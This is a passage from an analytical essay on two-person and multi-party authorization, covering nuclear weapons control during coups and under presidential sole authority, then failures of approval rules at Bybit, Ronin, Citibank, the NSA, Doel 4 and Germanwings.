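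Thiry had contradictory orders. The test had been planned for 24 April or later, then postponed to 1 May because the device needed more work. Within hours of hearing about the coup, de Gaulle brought it forward again. Challe, a fellow air force general, telephoned Thiry and asked him to hold off. Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French nuclear programme, remembered Challe's words as "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer and seems to have hesitated for about a day. The bad wind forecast for the 24th was a reason to wait, but the growing heat threatened to ruin the instruments if he waited too long. Pierre Billaud, the atomic energy commission's senior engineer at the site, suspected that Thiry was using the forecast as a pretext while he waited to see who would win.

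The troops at Reggan were another worry. More than 400 soldiers had come for an exercise around the explosion, and some units were fairly open about their sympathy for the coup. The base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert, supposedly as part of the exercise. When it was time to move the core of the device to the test tower, about 50 kilometres away, the technical director sent an empty convoy under heavy guard, and an engineer drove the core there in a small Citroën. Another witness says they chose the car for its suspension. The device exploded at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April. Nobody at the site knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

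The explosion yielded 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons instead of the expected 6 to 18, according to a classified report that leaked in 2010. Billaud blamed heat and blowing sand, and said that in normal circumstances Thiry should have postponed the test. Another account says the team had not finished preparing the part that starts the chain reaction. Both explanations suggest that the test was rushed for political reasons.

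Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. Three officials who had worked closely with him said so in interviews. A president who feared losing the device would presumably have ordered the team to detonate or wreck it without waiting for the exercise and the measurements. At Reggan, however, people did fear capture. The technical director thought the rebels might use the device to bargain with Paris, and he pressed Thiry to fire it. The usual story that fear of capture drove the test therefore seems to be wrong about de Gaulle but partly right about the people at the test site.

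Even if the generals had captured the device, they could hardly have used it as a weapon. Its parts were in separate stores, the machinery for assembling them was in the test tower, and nobody had designed the device to be moved and exploded elsewhere. They could still have announced that they had a bomb. To capture the device, they would have had to ask sympathizers at the base to fight their comrades, or fly perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men into the desert when they needed their troops to hold the coastal cities. Tertrais found no evidence that they planned to do either. Three of the four generals had also opposed the French nuclear programme.

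### Greece and Turkey, 1974

The United States had nuclear weapons in Turkey when the Turkish army overthrew the government in 1960. According to staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the situation was so unstable that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied this and said that officers had only done a routine review of the evacuation plans. The staff feared that coup leaders might seize a poorly guarded weapon and use it to threaten their rivals.

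The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

On 15 July 1974 the military junta in Greece staged a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, allies that both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, were now close to war. Americans had custody of the weapons, but Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned that many had no PALs, so anyone who overpowered the custodians of those weapons would not have needed a code. One account says that some commanders in the two quarrelling countries, which it does not name, wanted the weapons.

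An official Department of Defense history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, describes what Schlesinger did, but censors blacked out the most important words. When the Turks landed, he gave the US command in Europe an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. The uncensored words include "from surface-to-air missiles", so he was probably having nuclear warheads removed from them. During the crisis, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

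Schlesinger heard that the Turks were not fully cooperating. On 21 July he and Kissinger argued about a further step, also redacted, which they expected the Soviet Union to regard as "quite a plum". This could have been withdrawing the weapons altogether, but other concessions would also fit that description. That afternoon Washington gave the Greek and Turkish governments 12 hours to accept a ceasefire and made a threat that is also redacted. Both complied. The Greek junta fell within days, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to take a weapon during the change of government.

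The danger returned in 1975, this time from the Turkish government. Congress had stopped military aid to Turkey because of the invasion, and Turkey began taking over American installations. A record published by the National Security Archive shows President Gerald Ford discussing the weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Brown reported that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the weapon stores. Under existing instructions, the American officer in charge of a store could decide for himself whether to start shooting if he could not reach anyone outside. Brown wanted to change the instructions so that the officer would hold fire unless it was "an obvious raid". Schlesinger proposed telling the Turks there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

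The Turks left the weapons alone, and Brown thought they had behaved very responsibly. But at the time of the meeting, nearly fifteen years after Agnew had asked a sentry what he would do if the pilots ran for their aircraft, an armed American officer was still an important safeguard against an ally taking the weapons.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that they were taking over. They also took away his Cheget, a briefcase with communications equipment for ordering or approving a nuclear strike. Yazov and the chief of the General Staff had the only other two.

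Writers disagree about what the briefcases could do. According to Blair, whose account Sokolski and Tertrais summarize, a launch involved two commands. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff were meant to jointly form a "permission command" expressing the political decision. The forces then needed a "direct command", for which the General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces both had to act. The military was technically able to give the direct command without the permission command. In another account, the Soviet leader could authorize a strike, but the General Staff had to issue the command to carry it out. Writers also disagree about today's Russian system. Some say that all three briefcase holders must agree, while most informed sources say that any one of them is enough.

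On all but the strictest of these accounts, the generals did not physically need Gorbachev's consent. Taking his briefcase therefore removed someone who might have objected, but probably did not unlock anything. Yazov lost his own briefcase in the confusion, although two books say that the plotters had all three at some point. Even with all three, they would still have needed the General Staff and the commanders of the forces to launch.

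The chiefs of the three services with strategic weapons (the rocket forces, the navy and the air force) refused to help the plotters and decided to cut them off from the nuclear command network in case they gave a reckless order. General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the rocket forces, also visibly lowered the alert level of the mobile missiles. One historian says he did it to reassure Washington. Another says that the plotters had put the nuclear forces on alert before announcing their government, and that Maksimov recalled the missiles to their garrisons so that officers could supervise the crews directly.

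The divided system allowed the service chiefs to refuse to cooperate with the plotters, but it did not ensure that they would. If they had joined the plot, the same arrangement might have let them launch without any lawful political decision. Their refusal also carried a risk. For a few days the president had no briefcase and the plotters had no access, so the officers who could have launched the weapons had no legal authority to do so. If another country had attacked then, it is hard to see who could have given a valid order to retaliate.

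When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had strategic missiles on its territory, but Moscow had the launch codes. In late 1991 Ukraine tried to prevent Russia from launching the missiles, and it later ordered a study of whether it could bypass the codes. A government with its own engineers could work on defeating a lock for years, whereas coup plotters may have only a few days. Ukraine eventually gave up the weapons, so the public never learned whether its engineers would have succeeded.

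### Incirlik, July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. After the attempt failed, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik, an air base where the United States stores nuclear bombs. The National Security Archive put their number at 50 in 2019. There is no public report that the plotters tried to reach the bombs.

The commander ran the Turkish side of the base, but American troops had custody of the bombs, and he was not authorized to have the codes. If Elliott's 2005 list still applied, the bombs had Category F locks, the type with the longest codes. The coup attempt was largely over by the next morning, and a rebel unit that broke into a vault would almost certainly have failed to arm a bomb in that time.

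Locks on the bombs would not have kept rebels out of the vault or stopped them from holding American guards hostage. Rebels could also have announced that they had nuclear weapons, which might have caused panic whether or not the bombs could explode. With more time, someone might have broken open a bomb for its plutonium or uranium, because tamper protection can ruin the weapon but does not remove the nuclear material.

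It is also unclear whether Incirlik was one of the air bases that appear to hold encrypted codes. If it was, attackers who captured the right building and staff would have been closer to unlocking the bombs than the length of the code suggests. Staff could have destroyed the codes in time only if they had recognized that friendly troops had become a threat, and the base commander, who was best placed to warn them, was himself a suspect.

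A hostile government could be harder to deal with than a failed coup, because it could surround the base, refuse permission for flights and wait. This concern came up again in 2019, when Turkey and the United States fell out over Syria and Erdoğan complained publicly that Turkey was not allowed its own nuclear weapons.

### What restrained the plotters

Locks mattered little in most of these crises. There is no evidence of a code lock at Reggan, and many of the weapons that worried Schlesinger in 1974 had none. In 1991 the commanders' control over the launch system mattered, but they had to choose to use it against the plotters. Incirlik probably had the best locks, but nobody is publicly known to have tested them.

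Commanders' refusal mattered most in Moscow. Thiry's decision in 1961 is more famous but probably made less difference, because the coup had collapsed before he fired the device. If he had obeyed Challe, the government would have recovered the device within hours. A state cannot count on such refusals. Thiry took about a day to decide, and Mentré, his superior for the defence of the base, sided with the coup before changing his mind on the day of the test. Officers in other crises have also hesitated over unlawful orders, as some South Koreans did in December 2024.

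The plotters' lack of interest in the weapons may have mattered as much as anything else. The French generals thought of the device late, if they seriously considered it at all, and the Turkish plotters apparently left the bombs alone. A nuclear weapon is little use for taking over a capital, which requires troops, communications and the cooperation of officials. Tertrais sees the 1991 coup as different because control of nuclear weapons was central to it. Even then, the plotters may have wanted the briefcases partly to show that they were the government. When President Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his chief of security took his briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

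These crises were also short. The French and Soviet coups lasted about three days, and the main fighting in Turkey in 2016 lasted about a night. They are weak evidence of what would happen if one side in a civil war held a weapons depot for months.

Officials who feared losing nuclear weapons usually thought first about moving or destroying them, even when the weapons had some protection. The Joint Chiefs were prepared to wreck the Jupiters, and Schlesinger twice looked for ways to get weapons out of reach. In January 1990, after rebels in Azerbaijan stormed the edge of an army base to steal the nuclear weapons there, Moscow hurriedly began to withdraw tactical weapons from the smaller Soviet republics. China reduced the danger by separating its warheads from its missiles. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966, the Communist Party leader in Xinjiang is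 believed to have threatened indirectly to seize the nuclear test site. Mark Stokes, in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, suggests that the turmoil encouraged China to keep its warheads under a separate organization from the units that would fire them.

A good lock makes these emergency measures less urgent. A government that trusts the lock does not have to detonate a device early or leave an officer to decide whether to shoot at allied soldiers.

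A code lock stops only people who don't have the code, and the leaders of a coup are trying to replace the people who do. If they succeed, they can expect to inherit the codes. When Pakistan's army took power in 1999, a year after the country's first nuclear tests, a code lock could not have kept the weapons from the coup's leader, General Pervez Musharraf, because he already commanded the army and now ran the government as well.

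## Heads of state and commanders whom the rules do not bind

The American launch system exists to carry out the president's orders, so a president does not need to seize the nuclear codes. Authentication codes confirm only that an order comes from the president or his successor, and nobody else has to agree with it. In the 2018 article *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair describes the two-person rule as a ban on control by any single person "other than the president".

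Blair writes that only high-level military command centres, and not the president himself, hold the unlock codes for US missiles and bombers. These centres are chiefly the Pentagon's war room and alternates such as Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The code locks have therefore moved the ability to launch from the crews up to the centres. They restrain a crew that wants to fire without orders, but not a president whose orders the centres pass on.

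### From Truman's restraint to predelegation

Presidential control began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". In July 1948, when the armed forces wanted custody of the bombs, President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council adopted a written policy that the president would decide. Bombs had no locks then, so keeping them in civilian hands was the main physical barrier to unauthorized use.

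Knight-Boyle points out that the usual argument for sole authority today is that it lets the United States respond quickly. The rule was meant to make nuclear use less likely, but it now helps make such use possible within minutes.

President Eisenhower also wanted speed, so he delegated some of his authority. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president, but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

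If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, standing orders code-named Furtherance required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, apparently even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise these orders, and he did. One change required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

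Some predelegation outlasted Johnson's changes. Until 1992, the commander of North American air defence could use low-yield weapons under strict conditions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made predelegation less necessary.

For much of this time, commanders also had the physical means to launch. The leaders of Strategic Air Command needed no code from above until the 1970s, when its bombers and missiles received locks that required an outside code. While predelegation was in force, a commander who had lost contact with Washington could have had both the authority and the ability to start a nuclear war, restrained only by his instructions and his own judgement.

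A similar gap could open during a war today. For a limited strike, the command centre can send crews a selective code that unlocks only certain missiles. But a president who fears losing contact, perhaps because he is about to leave the White House by helicopter, has reason to release a universal code that unlocks them all. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, warn that Strategic Command or the Pentagon could then order more strikes without his approval, and crews could carry them out. He could not quickly revoke that ability, because installing new codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines would need days or weeks to return to port for theirs.

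### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering was training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. President Nixon was deep in the Watergate scandal. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering asked an instructor after class how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president.

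The Air Force took Hering off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he told a board of inquiry his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force maintained that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost his appeal, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975. He became a long-distance truck driver and later a counsellor.

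Slate's account is sympathetic to Hering, since its author had dedicated a book to him. But Russell Dougherty, an Air Force general, said Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key. Hering denied this and said he would have followed the order, but with a troubled conscience if nobody had told him what checks there were on the president.

The Air Force had a practical case, because an officer in an underground launch centre sees the order but not the events behind it, and so has little basis for judging whether it is lawful. If every crew could decide whether the president was sane, nobody could count on the missiles. Hering's refusal would also have achieved little, because a squadron would launch even if three of its five crews refused.

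None of this settles who should check the president. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), the historian Alex Wellerstein accepts that the officer in the silo should not make the judgement, and asks who should. The Air Force removed Hering without showing that anyone above him had the power to stop such an order.

### Schlesinger, Milley and the duty to refuse

In 1974 Defense Secretary Schlesinger was so worried about Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told military officials to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. Blair writes that Schlesinger and Kissinger both gave the instruction. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar at the end of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle writes that Milley grew more concerned after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he advised officers in the nuclear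 chain of command to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. Milley also called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack.

Schlesinger seems to have wanted the power to approve an order, while Milley asked to be told about it, which is easier to defend. The president needed neither man's consent. Knight-Boyle argues that officers would have had no obligation to follow either instruction, and even if someone had called Schlesinger or Milley, there might have been little they could lawfully do to stop an order. Blair thinks Schlesinger's step may have been prudent but was legally dubious and set a bad precedent. An official who can quietly require his own consent for the president's orders might also do it for worse reasons.

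Former commanders put more trust in the duty to refuse an illegal order. Kehler expects that if a president called without warning to order a strike, the officers who took the call would ask what was happening and bring in senior advisers rather than simply comply. Blair was much less confident. The senior officer on duty in the Pentagon's war room is normally a colonel, and his staff would send the order straight to the crews. The head of Strategic Command would receive it at the same time as the crews, and any cancellation he sent would almost certainly arrive too late. Submarine crews might give him longer, because they would surface to confirm an order that came without an earlier alert.

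Much therefore depends on whether a colonel would delay an authenticated order until a general could intervene. The colonel has no formal procedure for resisting an insistent president. If he refuses the order and a court later finds it lawful, he faces up to five years in prison, or possibly death in wartime.

The duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, and an order can be reckless without being illegal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who was "erratic in a war". He said a strike expected to kill 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if lawyers accepted that it would save 170 million Americans. In a war, a president could probably find a legal argument for many strikes that his advisers thought disastrous.

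### How other countries divide the decision

Some other nuclear states seem to require a second person's consent even when the order comes from their top leader. Wellerstein's comparison relies on incomplete information, as he acknowledges for several countries.

| Country | Who must consent to an order | Limits and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers have no formal veto |
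| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Military officers are meant to have no discretion |
| France | President and the general who heads his personal military staff, each with half of the codes | Unclear whether the general could start an order himself |
| Russia | Any two of the president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Disputed; the president's consent may be essential, or one person's may be enough |
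| China | Heads of two committees | One man heads both |
| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister | If one person holds both posts, another minister gives the second consent |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear whether anyone else can refuse |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, since 2010, as head of the National Command Authority | Unclear whether anyone else can refuse |
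| North Korea | Unknown | No reliable account |

In China, one person may hold both posts, so the need for a second person's consent can easily disappear. The reported Israeli rule prevents this. The French general works for the president, so he may find it hard to refuse him. But if Wellerstein's account is right, the general can block a launch by withholding his half of the codes, which no American adviser can do.

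### American proposals for a second consent

Most American proposals apply only to first use, so the president could still answer a nuclear attack alone. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Representative Ron Dellums proposed a similar rule. Three years later Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that a majority of a committee of congressional leaders should have to agree.

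Two national security specialists, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, would instead give the task to the cabinet. The defence secretary would certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the defence secretary certify both points to Congress. Neither plan would require anyone to judge whether the strike was wise. Blair considered the Betts and Waxman plan one of the strongest proposals, partly because it might catch an order forged by hackers. He added that the legal certificate would be a rubber stamp unless officials drew up firm guidelines in advance.

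A proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists comes closer to a real two-person rule. The president's first two successors, usually the vice-president and the Speaker, would both have to agree to a nuclear order before officers carried it out. If officers could not reach them in a reasonable time, the president could decide alone. The president can replace a defence secretary or attorney general who refuses, but he cannot dismiss either of these successors.

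When Knight-Boyle reviewed these ideas in September 2025, the president still had sole authority. Knight-Boyle thought legislation was unlikely to pass Congress, and that a later president could easily reverse any procedure the executive branch adopted on its own.

### Speed, deterrence and the Constitution

The objection about speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way. Exempting retaliation answers much of that objection, but someone must then decide whether an attack has begun or is close enough to count as one. Blair feared that the Markey–Lieu bill might leave a president unable to act in time against an imminent North Korean strike. He also thought the bill might not restrain the president enough, because once Congress had authorized first use, the president could act alone for the rest of the crisis.

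The people whose consent the president needed might also be unreachable. Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers often were not notified in time, and that sometimes none joined the emergency conference. Letting the president decide alone when the others cannot be reached would prevent paralysis, but a president who expected a refusal would then have a reason to keep them off the line. Officers would therefore need a clear rule on how hard to try to reach them.

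Blair makes a more radical proposal to remove the need for speed by eliminating silo-based missiles and the option to launch on warning, and relying on submarines and command posts that could survive an attack. With weeks to decide, a president would have little reason to bypass a second person. His plan would require the United States to rebuild much of its nuclear force and command system, while the other proposals mostly change who has to approve an order.

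Critics also argue that an enemy might try to paralyse the United States by killing someone whose consent was required. Wellerstein replies that a rule letting the president act alone in that case would remove much of the incentive. He notes that commanders once raised similar objections to code locks. He is more sceptical of the congressional bills. He doubts that their sponsors expect Congress ever to agree to a strike, so he regards the bills as disguised bans on first use. But Congress has often been willing to let presidents wage war, and some of its members have been more warlike than the president.

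The constitutional dispute concerns both Congress's power and who the second person should be. Knight-Boyle considers it undemocratic to let an unelected official veto a decision by the elected commander-in-chief. Wellerstein answers that the Constitution divides war powers between the president and Congress, and that no statute says who may order nuclear use. Truman claimed that the law gave him this power, but Wellerstein reads the Atomic Energy Act as covering only the transfer of weapons to the armed forces. Blair believed that Congress could ban first use by law, but thought it debatable whether Congress could add people to the president's chain of command. Congress could still withhold money for new weapons until the Pentagon added those people itself.

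A general's veto would weaken civilian control of the armed forces in a way that a second civilian's would not. This is awkward for people who defend the present system by saying that generals would refuse a mad order, because they already accept an unelected veto. Wellerstein challenges them to explain why it should stay informal. With a written rule, the colonel in the war room would at least know whose consent to wait for.

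## How multi-party authorization has fared in banking, computing and industry

Nuclear weapons offer few tests of multi-party authorization, and governments keep most of the results secret. Banks, software firms, airlines and power companies use the same idea every day, and their failures often become public through court evidence, accident reports and cryptocurrency ledgers that anyone can read. Many of these systems are also attacked far more often than missile bases, because there is money to steal. The published cases are a skewed sample, since a theft that a second approver prevents rarely makes the news. They show how these rules fail but not how often.

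### Bybit's signers and the altered screen

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record succeeded despite a rule requiring several people to approve each transfer. Bybit, an exchange, kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet", an account whose keys stay offline. At least three signers had to approve a transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like an ordinary transfer, and thieves took 401,347 ether and other assets, worth between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion.

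The signers thought they were moving funds to another of Bybit's own wallets, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, traced it to Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier whose web page the signers used. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes Sygnia as saying it had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. The intruders had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the page to deceive Bybit's signers specifically. The page showed them the transfer they expected, while their devices received a different transaction to sign.

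That transaction, which the signers had approved, replaced the program governing the wallet with one that the thieves controlled. From then on, the thieves needed nobody's approval.

The signers had one other chance to notice. An analyst quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says that they signed without verifying the full details on the hardware device that held the key. The criticism is fair but a little harsh, because such devices often showed only a long string of characters, which a signer could check only by working out the expected string on another computer. A Minuteman crew, by contrast, has a sealed card to compare with the order.

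The same kind of deception seems to have worked twice in 2024. In July WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million from a wallet that needed three approvals from its own signers and one from Liminal, an outside custody company. WazirX said that Liminal's page had displayed one transaction while the signers approved another. Liminal denied any breach of its systems. In October Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million after intruders infected the computers of at least three of its developers. Radiant said that the developers had checked the transactions on screen and in a separate simulation, and that everything had looked normal.

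More signers would have added little protection in these cases if they had read the same web page or used computers that the same intruders controlled. Even the outside company's approval did not prevent the theft at WazirX. The signers needed a second source of information about what they were signing, such as a device that showed the destination and amount in plain words and that the web page could not alter.

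### One intruder with several approvals

A rule can also require many approvals that all depend on one organization's security. Ronin, a network that handled money for players of an online game, required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approve withdrawals. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. In November 2021 the organization that ran a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission. Intruders who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore get all five signatures, and in March 2022 they took about $600 million. The company noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw money.

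Bangladesh's central bank lost money in a similar way in February 2016. Banks usually have one employee write a payment order and another approve it, but a thief with both employees' credentials can do both. SWIFT, the network that carries such orders, later warned its customers about thieves who had obtained valid credentials for staff who could create and approve messages. In the Bangladesh theft, the thieves ordered payments of almost $1 billion from the bank's account in New York and got away with $81 million. They lost one payment because staff at another bank queried a misspelling of "foundation". The thieves could not use the stolen credentials to approve the payment at that bank because it was a separate institution.

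### Citibank's three reviewers

On 11 August 2020, Citibank sent about $894 million by mistake, almost all of it the bank's own money, to the lenders on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank handled payments on the loan and had meant to send about $7.8 million in interest. The mistake in effect paid off the loan three years early, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

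Three people had reviewed the payment, under what the bank called a "six-eye" procedure. An employee of a contractor in India entered it, a colleague there checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. To pay the interest through the bank's software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required settings in three fields, but Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that all three reviewers believed one was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount, and the reviewers expected the interest to leave anyway.

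Furman's findings mainly describe three people with the same wrong idea of how the software worked. A fourth who shared it would probably have approved the payment too. Like the crane operator beside the warhead, the reviewers could watch the work but could not tell whether it was right. People often cite the case as an example of inattention, and a manager who had looked up the instructions might well have caught the mistake.

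The bank's reputation made the mistake harder to undo. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, because he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to believe such a sophisticated bank had made that mistake. The appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, and Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

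In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported that the employee who entered the payment and the official who checked it both missed the error. A third employee caught it about 90 minutes after it went through, because the bank's balances looked wrong. That employee was looking at different information from the first two, which probably mattered more than having a third person check.

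### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, gave journalists classified documents that he had copied on his own. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, responded with a two-person rule. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the general idea was that nobody should access sensitive information without another employee's approval.

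Three years after the leak, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had adopted. Its report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), has since been released with heavy redactions. One of the seven measures was two-person control of data centres and machine rooms, which the auditors found the agency had only partly put in place. At three of the four sites they visited, server racks and other sensitive equipment were unlocked, so anyone already inside the rooms could reach the machines. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys.

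Three of the other measures were in worse shape. The NSA had not fully installed the technology for monitoring administrators, nor had it reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number who could move data on removable media. It did not know how many people had originally been in either group, because it no longer had the spreadsheet for the first and the list for the second had become corrupted. The agency did take privileged access away from some users, but the auditors found that the number of people with such access then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) nevertheless credits the agency with culling its system administrators.

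The gap in monitoring may have mattered more than the open racks. A two-person rule at the door of a data centre does not stop an administrator who logs in from a desk elsewhere, so a person or software has to monitor what he does on the network.

In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. According to the inspector general's full report, the agency had only partly carried out some of the measures it counted as complete. A senior NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with first assessing specific risks. The agency replied that the leak had forced it to move quickly, and that nobody could eliminate the insider threat altogether.

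Urgency explains the problems of the first year better than it explains the later ones. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person controls for its data centres and equipment rooms, and Defense One (2019) reported the same finding. It appears again in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021, and word for word in the next report, which runs to March 2022, almost nine years after the leak.

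These public summaries omit how many sites broke the rule and how badly. In the last of those reports, the inspector general also found that the agency was consistently carrying out its policies in six of eight areas of computer security, up from one the year before. Compliance with the two-person rule may have lagged because the rule makes extra work for staff at every site on every shift, whereas a central office can do much of the work on other security measures. An agency can also announce such a rule in a day, and outsiders have no easy way to check whether anyone follows it.

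### Doel 4 and Germanwings

On 5 August 2014 someone at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated, and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant, so the incident released no radiation, but repairs kept the reactor out of service until December, at a cost usually put above $100 million. Investigators treated it as sabotage by an insider, but nobody has publicly identified the culprit. The operator, Electrabel, reportedly added cameras and required staff to enter some sensitive areas in pairs.

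A two-person rule suits this kind of sabotage, because one person did the damage by hand and a competent companion would have seen it. But the rule protects only the places that managers think to include, and before 2014 a turbine's oil valve was probably not a priority for anyone. The plant has had no publicly known repeat, but only one such attack there is known from the decades before, so the lack of a repeat is little evidence of whether the new rule works.

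Airlines adopted a two-person rule even faster, and some later dropped it. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. Crew outside could open the door with an emergency code, but Lubitz could override it with a cockpit switch, which was there in case a hijacker forced someone to reveal the code.

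Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. U.S. airlines already did this, usually by having a flight attendant stay in the cockpit while one pilot used the lavatory.

In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017, as did other German airlines. Critics, including the German pilots' union, argued that the rule created new dangers because the armoured door stayed open longer while people changed places, and an attentive passenger could predict when. The rule also gave many more people access to the cockpit, and airlines generally screened cabin crew less thoroughly than pilots. Sagan warned of a similar risk in adding guards, since each one could be a thief.

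Critics also doubted that a flight attendant would recognize a dangerous setting or could overpower a determined pilot. That objection seems weaker, because the attendant might only have had to let the captain back in. French investigators found that on the previous flight that morning, Lubitz briefly set the target altitude to 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. He seems to have been rehearsing, and to have waited until he was alone to do it.

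Whether the rule is worth keeping depends on the risk that a pilot left alone will crash the aircraft and the risk that someone will exploit the extra traffic through the cockpit door. Both risks are very small, and nobody can measure them well. EASA told airlines that dropped the rule to pay attention to how they screened and supported pilots. European regulations adopted in 2018 require airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before employing them and to give them access to a support programme. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz, who hid this from his employer. The American reliability programme for nuclear personnel is open to the same kind of concealment.

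### What one more approver would have changed

The table sorts the main cases by what failed, and asks whether another person of the same kind would have helped.

| Case | Approvals required | What failed | Would one more have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, 2025 | At least three signers | Accurate information | Probably not, if that person used the same page |
| Ronin, 2022 | Five of nine validators | Independence | Only if Sky Mavis had no access to the extra validator |
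| Citibank, 2020 | Three reviewers | Attention, and a shared misunderstanding | Only if that person knew the software better |
| NSA, after 2013 | Two people for data centres | Implementation | No, because the agency had not properly enforced the rule for two |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Apparently none | No second person | Probably |
| Germanwings, 2015 | None while a pilot was out | No second person | Perhaps, by opening the door |

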